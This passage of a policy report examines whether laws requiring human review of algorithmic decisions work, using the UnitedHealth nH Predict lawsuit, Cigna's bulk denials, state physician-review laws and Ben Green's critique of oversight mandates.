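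Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for inefficiency in just over a year. If SB 947 had applied and each dismissal had been a violation, the maximum penalty of $500 per violation would have totaled about $150,000. Workers cannot sue under the Act, so only the state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors can seek penalties. Such a fine may not do much to deter an employer that compares it with the cost of careful reviews.

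### Doctors who must decide denials

Some states have gone further in health insurance and reserved certain decisions for clinicians. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent medical judgment.

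Signing 50 denials at once, as former Cigna employees described, would be hard to reconcile with individual review. But neither law sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to publish how often physicians reject the software's proposals. An insurer might have a licence number and a signature on file for every denial, but Cigna could have produced those too. California's regulators can inspect the software, but they would also need to examine the physicians' work to find rubber-stamping.

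These state laws generally do not govern Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that Medicare pays for. Federal rules for those plans also require a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. A long-running lawsuit concerns whether one of the largest insurers followed such a process.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The estates of two Wisconsin men sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiaries on 14 November 2023 in *Estate of Lokken*. The case concerns nH Predict, software that compares a patient with six million others in a database and predicts how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). The complaint alleges that UnitedHealthcare used these predictions to end payment for care that doctors had prescribed.

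Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his stay in a nursing facility that July. His family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Dale Tetzloff had a stroke in October 2022, and UnitedHealthcare ended coverage after 20 days in a nursing facility. His wife won an appeal, but the insurer denied coverage again after 40 days.

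The company says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that it does not use nH Predict to make them. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need. The dispute is therefore about whether the tool's predictions influenced the decisions. Colorado's rules would presume that a prediction did if a reviewer had seen it, but in this case the plaintiffs have to prove it.

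The complaint's best-known statistic is weak evidence of how often the insurer was wrong. It claims an error rate of 90% because patients won more than 90% of appeals, but it also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 successes, with nothing known about the other 99,800 cases. If patients were ten times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a correct one, the formula in the previous section gives an error rate of 47%. If they were 50 times as likely, it gives 15%, which would still mean thousands of wrong denials. Appeal results can also understate the error rate, because failed appeals like Lokken's would count as evidence that the insurer was right even if a careful reviewer would have disagreed.

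In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. The court could compare that specific promise with the alleged conduct without interpreting Medicare's rules.

This ruling came 19 months after Lokken's death. Like the Cigna ruling, it left the allegations unproven but opened the way to discovery, in which a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. The most useful documents would show how long physicians spent on each case, how often they departed from the prediction and what happened to employees who did.

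### Insiders, and how long exposure takes

Employees can reveal pressures that a formal record leaves out. On the day the Lokken lawsuit began, the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. STAT based its report on internal documents and interviews with former employees. If managers applied this target to individual patients, an employee would have had less than five hours' leeway on a projected 20-day stay. Such a target would leave reviewers with very little authority, even if they were formally free to disagree with the algorithm.

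Official investigators can then check what insiders say. A US Senate subcommittee obtained company documents and reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Such a sudden doubling is a good reason to look at the reviewers' workload, though it does not prove that there was less review.

The law gives insiders some protection and, occasionally, a reward. An EU directive protects workers who report breaches of data protection law from retaliation. In the United States, the False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf when a company has defrauded it. They usually receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The Act might cover a Medicare contractor that collected payments after falsely certifying that clinicians had reviewed its denials.

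Insiders are more likely to notice an order to stop reviewing than a slow loss of attention. If nobody decided to cut review, there may be no incriminating memo to leak. The reviewers who know most about rubber-stamping would also be reporting their own conduct. At U.S. Bank, an employee who knew why the threshold tests had stopped left the reason out of the minutes.

The table compares how long several practices in this report lasted before outsiders found out. For UnitedHealth, the starting date comes from the period the lawsuit covers.

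| Practice | In use | Exposed | First official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank's alert caps | From 2004 | 2014, by an examiner | Order to review past transactions, 2015 |
| Cigna's bulk denials | By 2014 | 2023, by journalists | Ruling that part of a lawsuit could proceed, 2025 |
| Uber's automatic deactivations | From 2018 | 2020, in a complaint | Fine, 2026 |
| UnitedHealth's alleged use of nH Predict | By late 2019 | 2023, by journalists and a lawsuit | Ruling that two claims could proceed, 2025 |
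| Problems in Medicare's WISeR pilot | From January 2026 | September 2026, through a records request | None yet |

The average delay was probably longer than the table shows, because the table omits cases that nobody has exposed. The delay was shorter for WISeR partly because it is a government programme, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation could demand its records under a freedom of information law. The public has no such right to a private insurer's files. Even with that right, the group had to sue for WISeR's records, and CMS knew about the problems months before patients could read about them.

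### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Supporters of rules like Colorado's expect the burden of proof to change companies' behaviour before any dispute arises. A company that might need to show how long a manager spent on an application has to record it at the time, because it cannot reconstruct it two years later. An internal auditor can then use the record to look for a decline in review time. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot recall anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate, and employers measured only how fast recruiters worked.

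Ben Green doubts that requiring human oversight helps. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people for tasks that research suggests people cannot do reliably. The requirement can then do harm by reassuring the public enough for an agency to adopt a system that would otherwise be unacceptable, and by giving the agency someone to blame when the system fails.

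SmarterArticles applies related arguments by other scholars to California's new law. In 2019 Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only as rubber stamps. Including people this way can take a system outside laws on purely automated decisions. Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, because the operator takes the blame for a crash and so protects the company and its technology.

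One reply to Green, that weak review is still better than none, holds if the organisation would have used the system without a reviewer, because even a reviewer who stops one error in ten does some good. But if the promise of human review persuaded a legislature or a hospital board to accept the system, the fair comparison is with not using it at all, and Green's argument is much stronger.

Supporters can also reply that newer laws no longer treat a reviewer's presence as enough. Colorado's rules and the European guidelines also consider the reviewer's authority and information, and claims about these can be disproved. But these rules still describe the conditions for review rather than its results. The participants in the heart-sound trial had medical training, the original recordings and complete freedom to disagree with the software, yet by the end they did little better than guessing.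 An employer whose reviewers were equally ineffective might well rebut Colorado's presumption.

The laws handle blame better than the critics' warning might suggest. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not its staff, and the GDPR holds the organisation that makes a decision responsible even if it bought the software from someone else. Colorado's August draft also required deployers to protect reviewers from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. None of this stops a company from disciplining the employee who signed a bad decision. A reviewer who had 18 seconds per case should be able to point to the workload in the log, which is another reason to let reviewers see the records about them.

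Green proposes making agencies justify a system before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and the public could then review and reject the plan. This would deal with reviewers who were never able to do the job, but it would not detect those who could do it at launch and had stopped by the following year, unless the agency had to repeat the tests. Companies could meet a duty to repeat them by using seeded errors, but none of the laws described here requires that.
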